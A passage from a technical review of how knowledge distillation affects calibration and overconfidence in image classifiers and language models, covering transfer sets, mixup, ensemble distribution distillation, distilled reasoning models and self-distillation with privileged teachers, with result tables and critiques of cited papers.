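They also split CIFAR-100 in half and trained teacher ensembles on one half. Students distilled on the other half had better calibration and fidelity than students distilled on the teacher's own training images, but lower accuracy. A likely reason is that a teacher is less confident on images it hasn't trained on, so its soft targets reflect more of its uncertainty. Distilling on both halves gave the best results overall. A developer can apply this by holding some data back from the teacher, though this may make the teacher less accurate.

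Stanton and colleagues found that using random noise or images from unrelated datasets as the extra images made students worse on every measure than using ordinary crops and mirror images. This is compatible with Hein and colleagues' success with noise, because Stanton and colleagues measured performance on familiar test images, while Hein and colleagues wanted low confidence on unfamiliar ones. A student could perform worse on familiar images while becoming less confident on unfamiliar ones.

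Even the best choice of images had a modest effect on how often students agreed with their teacher. When the teacher was an ensemble of five networks, the highest agreement on test images was 86%, compared with 84.5% for students trained on crops and mirror images at a temperature of 4. Many students distilled from an entirely different teacher agreed with the ensemble almost as often.

Part of the problem is that students fail to match their teachers even on the transfer set. In the linear example, the student copies its teacher perfectly wherever it has data. Real students often don't:

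- With 50,000 synthetic images in the transfer set, a student with the same design as its teacher agreed with it on 95% of the training inputs.
- When the researchers instead rotated the images, flipped them vertically and changed their colors, agreement on the training inputs fell to 60%.
- A smaller network agreed with its identical teacher on 79% of training inputs after 300 passes through the data and on 83% after 5,000.

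The smaller network could match the teacher perfectly. When it started from a blend of the teacher's final weights (37.5%) and random weights (62.5%), training brought its agreement with the teacher to nearly 100%. From an ordinary random start, training settled on a worse solution. Widening the transfer set therefore specifies the teacher's behavior more fully but also makes that behavior harder to learn.

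Similar problems appear in language models. In *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation*, Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025) distilled models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and tested them on 19 reasoning and instruction-following tasks. Distillation improved the smaller models' average performance by up to 10%, but on math problems they found no significant correlation between a student's performance and its agreement with its teacher. A teacher that had not been fine-tuned for the task could reduce the student's performance by up to 40%. Adding inputs to a transfer set can therefore harm the student if the teacher handles them badly. The researchers mainly measured performance, agreement and similarity of reasoning, so it is unclear how the students' confidence changed.

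### Blended images

Mixup creates training inputs that lie between existing ones by blending two images, such as 70% of a cat photograph and 30% of a dog photograph. In ordinary training, it blends their labels in the same proportions. *Beyond Dark Knowledge* used these blends to distill four large image classifiers into a small one, a version of MobileNetV2. On CIFAR-100, the only targets were the teacher's predictions for the blended images. The teachers had never trained on blends, so they were also making predictions on unfamiliar inputs.

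The fairest comparison in the paper is between students of the same teacher, distilled with and without blends at a temperature of 2.

| Teacher | Without blends: confidence | Accuracy | ECE (points) | With blends: confidence | Accuracy | ECE (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-Large | 86.4% | 82.8% | 4.0 | 87.5% | 86.3% | 2.0 |
| ViT-B/16 | 87.4% | 82.8% | 4.8 | 88.8% | 85.8% | 3.2 |
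| ResNet152V2 | 88.0% | 82.0% | 6.1 | 88.9% | 84.1% | 5.0 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 76.6% | 79.6% | 3.1 | 77.5% | 81.1% | 3.6 |

Blending made each student about 1 point more confident. The overconfidence gap shrank for the first three because their accuracy rose by 2 to 3.5 points. The fourth student was underconfident, like its teacher, and became slightly more so. These results support blending as a way to improve accuracy, but they don't show that it makes a student more cautious.

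The paper makes the stronger claim that distillation with mixup reduces overconfidence by an order of magnitude compared with an undistilled baseline. Its baseline figures can't all be correct. On CIFAR-10, the baseline has a confidence of 98.6%, an accuracy of 96.4% and an ECE of 10.7 points. Confidence that high leaves very little room for underconfidence in any group, so the ECE could be at most about 5 points. On ImageNet, the baseline's confidence exceeds its accuracy by 15.9 points, but the reported ECE is 12.7, and ECE can never be smaller than that gap. The CIFAR-100 model trained with blends but no teacher has the same problem, with a gap of 10 points and a reported ECE of 4.8. That model would have been the best control for separating the effect of the blends from that of the teacher.

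*Beyond Dark Knowledge* also compared the teachers' predictions for the blends with the weighted average of their predictions for the two original images. A teacher that treated a blend as a mixture would predict this average. The teachers' predictions were far from it, especially for even blends. For the ResNet teacher, the mean KL divergence from this weighted average to its prediction peaked at 4.7 nats. A teacher would reach that value if it gave one of the two blended objects 98% and the other about 0.002%. Teachers' predictions can therefore be a poor guide to uncertainty just outside their training data.

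The divergence between the students' and teachers' predictions was 4 to 20 times as large on blends as on ordinary images, even though the students had trained on blends with the teachers' predictions as targets. This mismatch may have been an advantage here, because the students' predictions on blends were closer to mixtures than their teachers' were.

The researchers tested unfamiliar inputs with corrupted CIFAR-100 images but reported only accuracy. Under the most severe contrast reduction, the student of ConvNeXt-Large was 65.9% accurate, compared with 26.9% for the baseline. In the heaviest fog, the figures were 64.9% and 46.9%. Blended images look somewhat like low-contrast or foggy ones, which may explain why accuracy improved most on these corruptions. Under severe random noise, the same student was only 9.3% accurate, and the baseline 6.1%. When coarse blocks replaced fine detail,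 the student of ConvNeXt-Tiny was 14.1% accurate, below the baseline's 19.5%. Accuracy alone does not show whether the students became less confident as they made more errors.

Evidence on mixup outside distillation is also mixed. *On the Pitfall of Mixup for Uncertainty Calibration* (2023) cites experiments in which mixup improved calibration across many image classifiers and others in which it did not.

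### Recent tests on unfamiliar inputs

The most useful recent test, *Unknown-Traffic Detection, Calibration and Shortcut Reliance in Distilled Encrypted-Traffic Classifiers* (2026), includes the undistilled control that Englesson and Azizpour lacked. It covers models that identify which online service produced a stream of encrypted data. In use, these models also receive data from services absent from their training, which they should flag as unknown. The study found that the teacher's calibration and its ability to detect unknown services did not transfer to the student. A student trained without a teacher and then temperature-scaled matched the distilled student on every detection measure. This agrees with Li and Hoiem's earlier finding for photographs.

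The researchers compared how each student and two teachers scored the same traffic. Every student's scores resembled one teacher's more than the other's, even those of the control, a student trained without distillation (correlations of 0.749 and 0.707). Without that control, the researchers could have mistaken the resemblance for an effect of distillation.

This doesn't settle the question for distillation in general. The teacher was 96% accurate, and at a temperature of 1 its soft targets were almost the same as hard labels, so a student could learn little from them about the teacher's uncertainty. The researchers chose that temperature because it gave the best accuracy, but they point out that it was also the one that passed on none of the teacher's distinctive pattern of scores. A developer who tunes distillation only for accuracy may therefore remove the information needed to recognize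 unfamiliar inputs, however broad the transfer set is.

Results for text classifiers vary with the dataset. *Toward Efficient Uncertainty in LLMs through Evidential Knowledge Distillation* (2025) used Amazon reviews to train students from a teacher that combined predictions from several prompts, then tested the students on text from other sources, including YouTube and Yahoo. One type of student, which outputs a distribution over possible class probabilities, had a strong but "context-dependent" ability to detect the unfamiliar text. Its uncertainty estimates were sometimes better than its teacher's. The paper attributes this to side effects of the training procedure or the student's design, since the student couldn't have copied an ability that its teacher lacked.

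Much of the other recent work on unfamiliar inputs measures accuracy. *Do Student LLMs Inherit OOD Robustness?* (2026) defines success as a language model's expected accuracy on shifted data. *Beyond Dark Knowledge* cites ShiftKD, a 2025 benchmark in which more than thirty distillation methods all performed substantially worse under distribution shift. *Trust the uncertain teacher*, which did measure confidence, leaves testing under real-world distribution shift to future work.

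Coverage is harder to achieve for agents, which are language models that carry out tasks over many steps. Each action affects what the agent sees next, so small errors in imitation can add up and lead the student into situations that its teacher rarely meets. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) explains that confidence estimates fitted to the teacher would then be too optimistic, because the teacher could still complete the task from there but the student might not be able to. On-policy distillation should improve coverage, but the review found no study that measured whether a student agent's confidence matched its success rate on whole tasks.

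## What is lost when several teachers are averaged into one student

When the teacher is an ensemble, standard distillation trains the student on the average of its members' predictions. The average preserves the ensemble's overall confidence but doesn't show whether low confidence comes from members disagreeing or from each member being unsure. More importantly for overconfidence, the members rarely disagree about the inputs they trained on, so targets computed on those inputs contain little of the uncertainty the members would show on unfamiliar ones.

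### Two kinds of doubt

A model may be unsure because the input is ambiguous. If a photograph is too blurry to show whether the animal is a cat or a dog, more training data won't help. Researchers call this data uncertainty, or aleatoric uncertainty. A model may also be unsure because it has learned too little about the kind of input it is given, such as a breed of dog missing from its training set. This is knowledge uncertainty, or epistemic uncertainty, and more data would reduce it.

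A single network's probabilities don't show whether a prediction is uncertain because the outcome itself is unpredictable or because the network had too little relevant training data. Comparing the predictions of an ensemble's members can show the difference. The members usually have the same design and training data but different random starting weights. They should agree when the data are sufficient to determine the probabilities, even if those probabilities are 50/50. With little relevant data, the starting weights have more influence and the predictions diverge.

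Malinin, Mlodozeniec and Gales (2019), in *Ensemble Distribution Distillation*, use entropy to separate the two. If pₘ is the prediction of member m and p̄ is the average prediction, then

H(p̄) = average H(pₘ) + average KL(pₘ‖p̄)

The left side is the total uncertainty. The first term on the right is data uncertainty, and the second, which measures disagreement, is knowledge uncertainty. The table applies the equation to two invented ensembles.

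| Members' predictions | Average | Total entropy (nats) | Data uncertainty | Knowledge uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All say 50/50 | 50/50 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| Half say 99/1, half say 1/99 | 50/50 | 0.693 | 0.056 | 0.637 |

A student trained on the average can't tell these ensembles apart. Training it on each member's prediction in turn doesn't help, because the average of the members' soft-target losses equals the loss for their average prediction:

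average(−Σₖ pₘₖ ln qₖ) = −Σₖ p̄ₖ ln qₖ

The student gives 50% in both cases, as the ensemble does, so it isn't necessarily overconfident. But its user can no longer distinguish an ambiguous input from an unfamiliar one. When Malinin and colleagues tested a CIFAR-100 ensemble on LSUN, a collection of scene photographs, total entropy separated unfamiliar images from familiar ones with an AUROC of 0.824, while knowledge uncertainty alone reached 0.884. For a CIFAR-10 ensemble, the two measures did equally well, probably because few CIFAR-10 images are ambiguous.

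### Why disagreement seldom enters the targets

Large networks can fit almost every training image, which leaves them little room to disagree on those images. In *Diversity Matters When Learning From Ensembles*, Nam, Yoon and colleagues (2021) show eight networks giving nearly identical predictions for CIFAR-10 training images. The average of such predictions is close to a hard label, so it gives the student no information about an unfamiliar photograph that half the networks would classify as a dog and half as a horse. This may be partly why Englesson and Azizpour's student was more confident than its ensemble on images of street numbers.

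Malinin and colleagues saw the effect in a simulation with 100 networks and three classes of points arranged in spirals. They trained a student to reproduce the networks' disagreement as well as their average. The student succeeded near the spirals, but its knowledge uncertainty was too low in some areas far from the training data. Adding a ring of distant points to the student's training data, with the ensemble's predictions as targets, largely fixed this.

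Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) show in *Knowledge Distillation of Uncertainty using Deep Latent Factor Model* that, if the predictions change smoothly, the student's error at a new input is at most its error at the nearest distillation input plus a constant times the distance between them. Far from the distillation inputs, this bound is too loose to be useful. They recommend distilling on validation data, which the teachers haven't trained on. This fits Stanton and colleagues' finding that students were better calibrated when distilled on images new to their teachers.

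### Ensemble distribution distillation

Malinin and colleagues' method addresses the first loss by training the student on the whole set of predictions:

1. Each member predicts every input in the transfer set, and the researchers store the predictions separately. An ensemble of 100 networks gives 100 targets per image.
2. For each class k, the student outputs a positive number αₖ, the exponential of its logit. Together these numbers define a Dirichlet distribution, which describes how likely each possible set of class probabilities is.
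3. Training makes the members' actual predictions as likely as possible under that distribution. With M members, the loss is L = −(1/M) Σₘ ln Dir(pₘ; α).
4. Training starts at a high temperature and gradually lowers it to 1. Without this, the members' predictions are close to 100% for one class, where an untrained student's distribution has almost no probability, and training is difficult.

The student's probability for class k is αₖ divided by the sum of all the α values. A larger sum means the student predicts closer agreement among the members. With two classes, α values of (50, 50) describe members that all give roughly 50/50, while (0.24, 0.24) describes members that mostly give a high probability to one class or the other. The average is 50/50 in both cases, but a single run of the student is now enough to calculate both kinds of uncertainty.

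The Dirichlet distribution can't represent every pattern of disagreement. For the second ensemble in the table above, the best fit has both α values at about 0.24. This fit lowers knowledge uncertainty from 0.64 to 0.43 nats and raises data uncertainty from 0.06 to 0.26, because the distribution places some probability between the two groups of members. Malinin and colleagues also found that their CIFAR-10 student was more uncertain than the ensemble on unfamiliar photographs.

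### Detecting unfamiliar images

The main experiments used ensembles of 100 image classifiers. The table gives the AUROC for separating familiar test images from two unfamiliar collections. Some students also trained on extra unlabeled images, which came from CIFAR-100 for the CIFAR-10 models and vice versa.

| Model and measure | CIFAR-10 vs. LSUN | CIFAR-10 vs. Tiny-ImageNet | CIFAR-100 vs. LSUN | CIFAR-100 vs. Tiny-ImageNet |
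|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undistilled control, total | 0.913 | 0.889 | 0.756 | 0.705 |
| Ordinary student, total | 0.890 | 0.869 | 0.738 | 0.685 |
| Ordinary student with extra images, total | 0.886 | 0.865 | 0.806 | 0.742 |
| Dirichlet student, total | 0.915 | 0.886 | 0.806 | 0.744 |
| Dirichlet student, knowledge | 0.922 | 0.888 | 0.838 | 0.772 |
| Dirichlet student with extra images, knowledge | 0.938 | 0.906 | 0.865 | 0.805 |
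| Ensemble, knowledge | 0.944 | 0.914 | 0.884 | 0.817 |

Without extra images, the ordinary student was about 2 points worse than the control in every column, and each difference was larger than two standard deviations of either model's results across training runs. So ordinary distillation seems to have made detection slightly worse instead of passing on the ensemble's advantage. The Dirichlet student did better, and with extra images it came within 2 points of the ensemble.

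It's less clear that the gain came from learning the members' disagreement. On CIFAR-100 against LSUN, the Dirichlet student beat the ordinary one by 10 points. It led by about 7 when both used total entropy, and the separate measure of knowledge uncertainty added only 3. Some of the remaining gain may be a side effect of the Dirichlet loss, which made the student more uncertain than its teacher on unfamiliar images.

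Because these scores are rankings, they don't show whether confidence on the unfamiliar images was low enough. On familiar CIFAR-100 images, the Dirichlet student had an expected calibration error of 4.9 points, compared with 8.2 for the ordinary student, 9.3 for the control and 1.2 for the ensemble.

### Changing images to make the teachers disagree

Nam and colleagues addressed the second loss by altering the training images. Their student consists of several subnetworks that share most of their weights, and each one imitates a different member of the ensemble. For every training image x, the method picks one member at random and draws a random weight between −1 and 1 for each class. It then moves the image a small step η in the direction that most increases the weighted sum of that member's probabilities:

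x̃ = x + η · ∇ₓ(w · p(x)) / ‖∇ₓ(w · p(x))‖

All the members then make predictions on the altered image, and each subnetwork trains on its own teacher's prediction. These small changes to the image made the members disagree much more, while random noise had almost no effect. The next table shows results for ensembles and students with four parts on CIFAR-100 and its corrupted version.

| Model | Familiar: accuracy | ECE (points) | ECE after temperature scaling | Corrupted: accuracy | ECE (points) |
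|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undistilled control | 80.3% | 9.4 | 2.7 | 52.4% | 25.5 |
| Student, ordinary images | 80.5% | 7.3 | 2.1 | 53.0% | 21.6 |
| Student, altered images | 81.9% | 2.3 | 2.6 | 53.9% | 10.4 |
| Ensemble | 82.5% | 3.5 | 2.2 | 53.9% | 9.6 |

On familiar images, temperature scaling removes the method's advantage in calibration but not in accuracy. On corrupted images, training on the altered images halved the student's ECE and brought it close to the ensemble's. Temperature scaling might have achieved some of this reduction too, but Nam and colleagues don't report temperature-scaled results for corrupted images. The benefit was much smaller on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, where ECE fell from 19.6 to 17.8 points and accuracy dropped by 2 points.

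The CIFAR-100 student's mean entropy on images of street numbers was 2.07 nats, almost the same as the ensemble's 2.09. A uniform prediction over 100 classes would give 4.61, so the student was matching an ensemble that was itself overconfident on images belonging to none of those classes.

Disagreement among teachers does not by itself help the student. When Nam and colleagues altered the images to make a teacher's predictions as wrong as possible, the student's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 93.3%, compared with 94.0% under standard distillation.

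A change to the image, chosen for one teacher, may also fail to make the others disagree. *Improving Ensemble Distillation With Weight Averaging and Diversifying Perturbation* (Nam, Lee and colleagues, 2022) therefore moves each image toward a point where two teachers disagree but two of the student's subnetworks still agree. After training, it averages the subnetworks into a single network to save computation. That network may be less confident where its teachers disagreed, but its output no longer distinguishes their disagreement from ambiguity in the image.

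### Newer methods and language models

Later results for Dirichlet students have been less favorable. Park, Lee and colleagues tested a newer version of the method on CIFAR-100 and found an accuracy of only 67.6%, compared with 79.3% for an ensemble of small students that each copied one teacher. They attribute the weakness to unstable training. Their alternative, Gaussian distillation, treats the members' logits as an average plus random variation:

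f(x) = μ(x) + Φ(x) · z

The student learns the average μ and a set of patterns Φ in which the members vary. Drawing new random numbers z simulates new members without running the whole network again. This student was 79.7% accurate, but its ECE was 9.5 points, compared with 7.4 for the Dirichlet student and 1.4 for the teachers. The paper's claim that its method consistently gives the best uncertainty estimates doesn't hold for ECE, though this student did have the lowest log loss among the students.

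The researchers also distilled four fine-tuned RoBERTa language models into a smaller model on three text-classification tasks. Gaussian distillation had a lower ECE than the ensemble of small students on two of the three. They didn't measure confidence on unfamiliar text.

*Toward Efficient Uncertainty in LLMs through Evidential Knowledge Distillation* tested a Dirichlet student, which predicts a distribution over possible class probabilities, using Mistral 7B, a language model with about 7 billion parameters. The teacher's disagreement came from differently worded prompts, not from separately trained models. The Dirichlet student separated YouTube comments from familiar Amazon reviews with an AUROC of 0.96 using total entropy, compared with 0.92 for an ordinary student and 0.86 for the teacher. On SST2, a set of short texts labeled by sentiment, the Dirichlet student scored 0.82, the ordinary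 student 0.45 and the teacher 0.40.

The student's data uncertainty detected unfamiliar inputs as well as its knowledge uncertainty did on SST2 (0.82 for both) and better on YouTube (0.99 against 0.90). Knowledge uncertainty should have been the better detector if the student had learned its teacher's knowledge uncertainty. The teacher's poor score on SST2 may not be a fault. Judging sentiment in a different kind of text is much the same task, so a model that still answers well need not be less confident.

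Text generation needs a different approach because the model makes a new prediction at every token. Park, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Epistemic Uncertainty Estimation for Large Language Models via Knowledge Distillation*, use several small student models to estimate a larger model's knowledge uncertainty. They train the students on separate parts of the data so that the students' predictions continue to differ. The estimate adds the students' disagreement to the KL divergence from their average prediction to the larger model's. In tests with Llama models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, this method reduced estimation error by up to 37% compared with other methods.

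The reference values came from copies of one 8-billion-parameter model with random noise added to their weights, and these copies may not behave like separately trained models. The second part of the estimate can also be large simply because the small models lack information that the large one has. The paper argues that on-policy distillation with reverse KL would make the students too similar and too confident, which agrees with the lower entropy Zucchet and Linderman measured.

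*Dist2ill* (2025) still distills the average prediction for classification. For open-ended tasks, it trains a student to write several candidate answers and give each a probability. The student's output can show that the teacher's answers varied, but not whether the question was ambiguous or the teacher lacked the knowledge to answer it.

### Teachers that are overconfident and alike

Fathullah and Gales (2022) point out in *Self-Distribution Distillation* that distilling a distribution is useful only if the ensemble's members disagree and aren't overconfident. Many large image classifiers fit their training data almost perfectly, so an ensemble of them has little disagreement for a student to learn. Fathullah and Gales instead create disagreement inside a single network by adding random noise before the last layer, and they train the network to predict the spread of the resulting outputs.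 This avoids training an ensemble, but the spread depends on the noise the developer chooses.

Altered images and extra data can only reveal differences that already exist between the teachers. Networks with the same design and training data may make the same mistake on an unfamiliar input. If every teacher assigns 99% probability to the same wrong answer, their knowledge uncertainty is zero, and a student that exactly copies the full set of predictions will be just as overconfident.

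## Why language-model students sound certain without the evidence

A language model can sound certain by stating a high confidence score, wording its answer firmly, or answering when it could decline. A student can learn these habits from its teacher's text without having the teacher's evidence. A larger teacher may have learned facts that the student hasn't, and a privileged teacher has the answer in its prompt.

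### Asserting facts that only the teacher knows

Suppose a teacher model writes answers to 100 factual questions. It can answer 90 correctly and states those answers plainly, but it hedges on the other 10. The student can answer only 40 correctly, all of them among the teacher's 90. Training therefore teaches the student to answer plainly on 50 questions it can't answer correctly. If it copied the teacher's behavior perfectly, it would hedge on only 10 of the 60 questions it can't answer correctly.

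The student can reduce its loss on those 50 questions by memorizing each fact. Knowing a fact justifies answering that question without hedging, but doesn't help with other questions. The student can also learn to answer questions of this form with a specific name or date, stated confidently. That habit carries over to every new question, including those whose answers it has never seen.

In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande and colleagues fine-tuned open models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on text from ChatGPT. These students learned ChatGPT's style much better than its facts. Human raters judged them competitive with ChatGPT, but on tasks that the training text covered poorly, the fine-tuning closed little or none of the gap between the original models and ChatGPT.

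Two studies from 2024 investigated the cause in models fine-tuned without a teacher. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman and colleagues varied the share of training questions whose answers the model didn't already know. The model learned those answers slowly, and became more likely to answer other questions falsely as it did. In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang and colleagues found that a model's wrong answers to unfamiliar questions resembled the answers it had seen for unfamiliar training examples. Training the model to respond "I don't know" to those examples can therefore make it more likely to say so when new questions are unfamiliar. In distillation, the examples would have to be relabeled for each student, because students may know different facts.

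### Reasoning models distilled from larger ones

A reasoning model writes out a long series of steps before it answers. Developers often train large reasoning models with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, and then fine-tune smaller models, called students, on the large models' reasoning. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared five students with the models each was fine-tuned from in *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* Four of the students learned from DeepSeek-R1, and the fifth, Qwen3-14B, learned from larger Qwen models.

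| Starting model | SimpleQA: before | After | TriviaQA: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 5.1% | 5.2% | 64.3% | 58.6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 9.7% | 7.4% | 64.1% | 63.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.2% | 3.9% | 63.2% | 47.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 21.9% | 16.9% | 74.1% | 75.2% |
| Qwen3-14B | 7.8% | 5.2% | 60.6% | 62.3% |

Average accuracy on the two quizzes fell for all five students, by 0.4 to 9.6 points. DeepSeek-R1 itself did better on both quizzes than DeepSeek-V3, a comparable model without the reasoning training. Yao and colleagues suggest that the students learned the format of reasoning without learning to use it to search their own knowledge. They also found that these students often repeated a flawed idea in different words.

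Accuracy can also fall without distillation. Two of three models trained by reinforcement learning alone did worse on both quizzes, and one fell from 45.4% to 15.5% on TriviaQA. Lower accuracy means overconfidence only if confidence doesn't fall with it. Yao and colleagues report that output probabilities matched correctness poorly in both the distilled models and those trained by reinforcement learning alone. The models' internal activations had also lost some information about uncertainty.

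A student's reasoning can still sound certain when its accuracy drops sharply. In *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, a judge model rated how decisive each reasoning step sounded, from 0 to 1. The table compares an 8-billion-parameter student of DeepSeek-R1 with QwQ-32B, a larger model that was itself trained with reinforcement learning.

| Questions | Student: accuracy | Decisiveness | QwQ-32B: accuracy | Decisiveness |
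|---|---|---|---|---|
| LegalBench (legal reasoning) | 76.2% | 0.67 | 82.3% | 0.62 |
| MuSR (multi-step reasoning) | 63.9% | 0.67 | 65.3% | 0.54 |
| AIME (competition math) | 62.8% | 0.83 | 86.9% | 0.75 |
| SuperGPQA (graduate-level science) | 40.4% | 0.74 | 46.7% | 0.68 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 6.3% | 0.68 | 11.2% | 0.55 |

The student sounded as decisive on Humanity's Last Exam, where it got 6% right, as on the legal questions, where it got 76% right. It was more decisive and less accurate than QwQ-32B on all five sets, but QwQ-32B is four times as large, so the difference may come from size rather than distillation. The decisiveness ratings cover the steps as well as the final answer, so subtracting accuracy from them wouldn't measure overconfidence.

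A student might also inherit a habit of guessing. Reinforcement learning that rewards only correct answers gives a model no credit for admitting ignorance, so a guess is always worth trying. *Distillation Traps and Guards* (2026) examined questions that students had usually answered correctly before distillation but got wrong afterward. One recurring failure was a fluent but false answer, most often to a factual question. The researchers hypothesize that reinforcement learning had made the teachers overconfident guessers and that distillation passed this habit on to the students.

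More direct evidence that students copy stated confidence from text comes from Xi and colleagues, who fine-tuned the base version of Qwen3-14B on the finished model's written reasoning, including its stated confidence. The student was almost as badly calibrated as the model it imitated. When they replaced the confidence numbers before training, calibration error fell sharply. Teacher and student were the same size and came from the same base model, so the student could learn misplaced confidence without a large difference in knowledge between the two.

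### A teacher that has seen the answer

On-policy self-distillation uses the model itself as the privileged teacher. In self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT), the teacher's prompt includes a reference answer from the training data. In self-distillation policy optimization (SDPO), the prompt includes feedback on the task or one of the model's own successful attempts.

Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, measured how such information changes the way a model writes. They chose 100 math problems that a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model solved in one-eighth to one-half of its attempts, and counted uses of ten expressions of doubt, such as "wait", "maybe" and "hmm". The last column is calculated from their averages.

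| Information in the prompt | Accuracy | Tokens per answer | Doubt words per answer | Doubt words per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem only | 30% | 13,054 | 182.5 | 14.0 |
| Solution without its reasoning | 78% | 12,036 | 159.8 | 13.3 |
| Answer written earlier with the full solution in view | 95% | 2,808 | 24.1 | 8.6 |
| Full solution with its reasoning | 98% | 1,873 | 8.8 | 4.7 |

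When given the full solution, the model wrote much shorter answers, with about a third as many doubt words for their length. This confidence was appropriate because the model got 98% of the problems right. It becomes a problem when a student learns to write this way without access to the solution.

To test this, Kim, Luo and colleagues trained the model on 800 correct answers it had written with access to the solutions. Its accuracy fell from 54.8% to 20.2% on the 2024 AIME problems and from 92.2% to 65.5% on MATH500. When they trained it instead on 800 correct answers it had written without the solutions, accuracy fell only slightly, to 51.0% and 90.9%. Selecting correct answers was therefore not enough to cause the large drop.

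The guided answers were also about one-sixth as long as the others, so shorter reasoning may have reduced the student's accuracy along with the loss of expressed doubt. The researchers also penalized the doubt words during reinforcement learning without a teacher. Accuracy fell again, though by less than under SDPO. The penalty also shortened the answers, so this test doesn't fully separate the two explanations either. These experiments measured wording and accuracy but not calibration.

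*One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of self-distillation, argues that the risk also grows the more a piece of information presupposes the solution. It treats a complete worked solution as riskier than partial information such as error feedback. This agrees with the table, where the model kept most of its doubt words when the solution came without its reasoning.

### Three propositions about privileged teachers

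Zhang and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation of why a privileged teacher should make its student overconfident. Let μ(x) be the student's success rate on question x, z the information that only the teacher sees, and t(x, z) the chance of success given x and z.

Their first proposition concerns what a student can infer from the question alone. It assumes that z says something about whether an answer is right that x does not. The value of t(x, z) then varies with z, so no student that sees only x can always match it. The guess with the lowest squared error is the average over z:

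best guess = E[t(x, z) | x] = μ(x)

The remaining error is the variance of t(x, z) for a given question. Suppose a student solves a problem in one attempt out of four, and a checker with the answer key gives 100% to right attempts and 0% to wrong ones. The student's best single guess is 25%, which has an average squared error of 0.19. If it always claimed 100%, the error would be 0.75.

The best guess is the student's own success rate, so a student that learned it would be perfectly calibrated. The proposition shows that the student can't access all the information its teacher has, but this doesn't imply overconfidence. Zhang and colleagues argue that distillation forces the student to memorize the teacher's value for each answer instead of learning the average. However, a student that can't tell the cases apart must give them all the same value, which under forward KL is the average.

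Reverse KL produces more extreme confidence than forward KL. If the checker assigns 99% confidence to right attempts and 1% to wrong ones, a student that succeeds three times in four would learn a confidence of about 75% under forward KL and 91% under reverse KL. But a student that succeeds once in four would learn about 9% under reverse KL, which is too low. Because reverse KL exaggerates confidence in both directions, it can't explain why these students are nearly always too confident.

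The second proposition concerns entropy. It assumes that z carries information about which reasoning, A, the model will write. Knowing z then lowers the average entropy by exactly that amount of information, I:

H(A | X, Z) = H(A | X) − I(A; Z | X)

This is the same equation that splits an ensemble's uncertainty into the members' own uncertainty and their disagreement, except that prompts replace members. It holds only if the student's distribution is the average of the teacher's distributions over all possible z. A language model given two different prompts isn't guaranteed to meet this condition, but Kim, Luo and colleagues measured a loss of doubt words, which suggests that the teacher does become more certain.

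A more certain teacher doesn't always produce a more certain student, because the student may have to split its probability between conflicting targets. Zhang and colleagues rely on reverse KL to make the student sharper. Zucchet and Linderman found support for this effect when they trained Olmo 3 7B on chemistry questions with SDPO. Entropy collapsed under reverse KL but stayed stable under an even mixture of the two divergences. Zhang and colleagues also used reverse KL in their SDPO runs, which included the same model and questions from the same chemistry collection.

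The argument is weaker for SDFT. Zucchet and Linderman point out that the paper introducing SDFT reports using reverse KL, but its code uses forward KL. They also measured token entropy, which may not track the confidence a model states in words.

Developers choose z because it helps, so the third proposition from Zhang and colleagues assumes that the teacher succeeds at least as often as the student on every question and more often on some. The teacher's average success rate must then be higher than the student's. In the math experiment, a model was right 98% of the time when it had seen the full solution and 30% of the time when it had not. A student that learned to state its teacher's success rate would be overconfident by 68 percentage points.

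In the first proposition, averaging over z gave the student's own success rate. When every z is a correct solution, the average is much higher, so any loss that makes the student match the teacher can make it overconfident.

The proof's conclusion follows almost immediately from its assumption, so the proof only compares average success rates. A student becomes overconfident, however, only if the teacher states high confidence, the student copies it, and the student's accuracy lags behind. The prompts that Zhang and colleagues publish show how the teacher could end up stating high confidence. In their SDFT example, the reference answer in the teacher's prompt ends with a stated confidence of 1.0, which the teacher can repeat.

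The student may improve enough on questions like those in training to justify some of its new confidence, but it may keep that confidence on unfamiliar questions without a matching improvement in accuracy. In tests on a subject the models hadn't trained on, the gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.5 to 8 points wider after SDFT than before.

### Confidence rose, but the gap narrowed

Zhang and colleagues measured stated confidence before and after both kinds of self-distillation. Each cell below gives the overconfidence gap, which is mean confidence minus accuracy, in percentage points.

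| Model and task | Before | After SDFT | After SDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, science | 89.7 − 31.0 = 58.7 | 97.2 − 49.1 = 48.1 | 93.5 − 80.6 = 12.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, tool use | 97.1 − 64.7 = 32.4 | 99.6 − 67.6 = 32.0 | 97.3 − 66.2 = 31.1 |
| Olmo 3 7B, science | 83.1 − 33.8 = 49.3 | 88.2 − 45.2 = 43.0 | 94.9 − 63.0 = 31.9 |
| Olmo 3 7B, tool use | 91.1 − 54.4 = 36.7 | 98.1 − 67.6 = 30.5 | 98.5 − 68.0 = 30.5 |

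In Zhang and colleagues' table, mean confidence rose in all eight comparisons, as the theory predicts, but accuracy rose more, so the gap between them narrowed in all eight. Their statement that self-distillation widened the gap in almost all settings is therefore wrong.

For Qwen3-8B on tool use, the gap hardly changed. The SDFT accuracies on that task all match whole numbers of correct answers out of 68. If the test had 68 questions, one answer changes accuracy by 1.5 points, which is more than either change in the gap. The science results are clearer, since SDFT raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy by 18 points.

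The models remained badly overconfident after training. In one example, a user asked for the text of Proverbs 18:24 from a Bible database. After SDFT, the model made the call wrong by adding a translation and a language that the user hadn't requested, yet it gave its action a confidence of 1.00.

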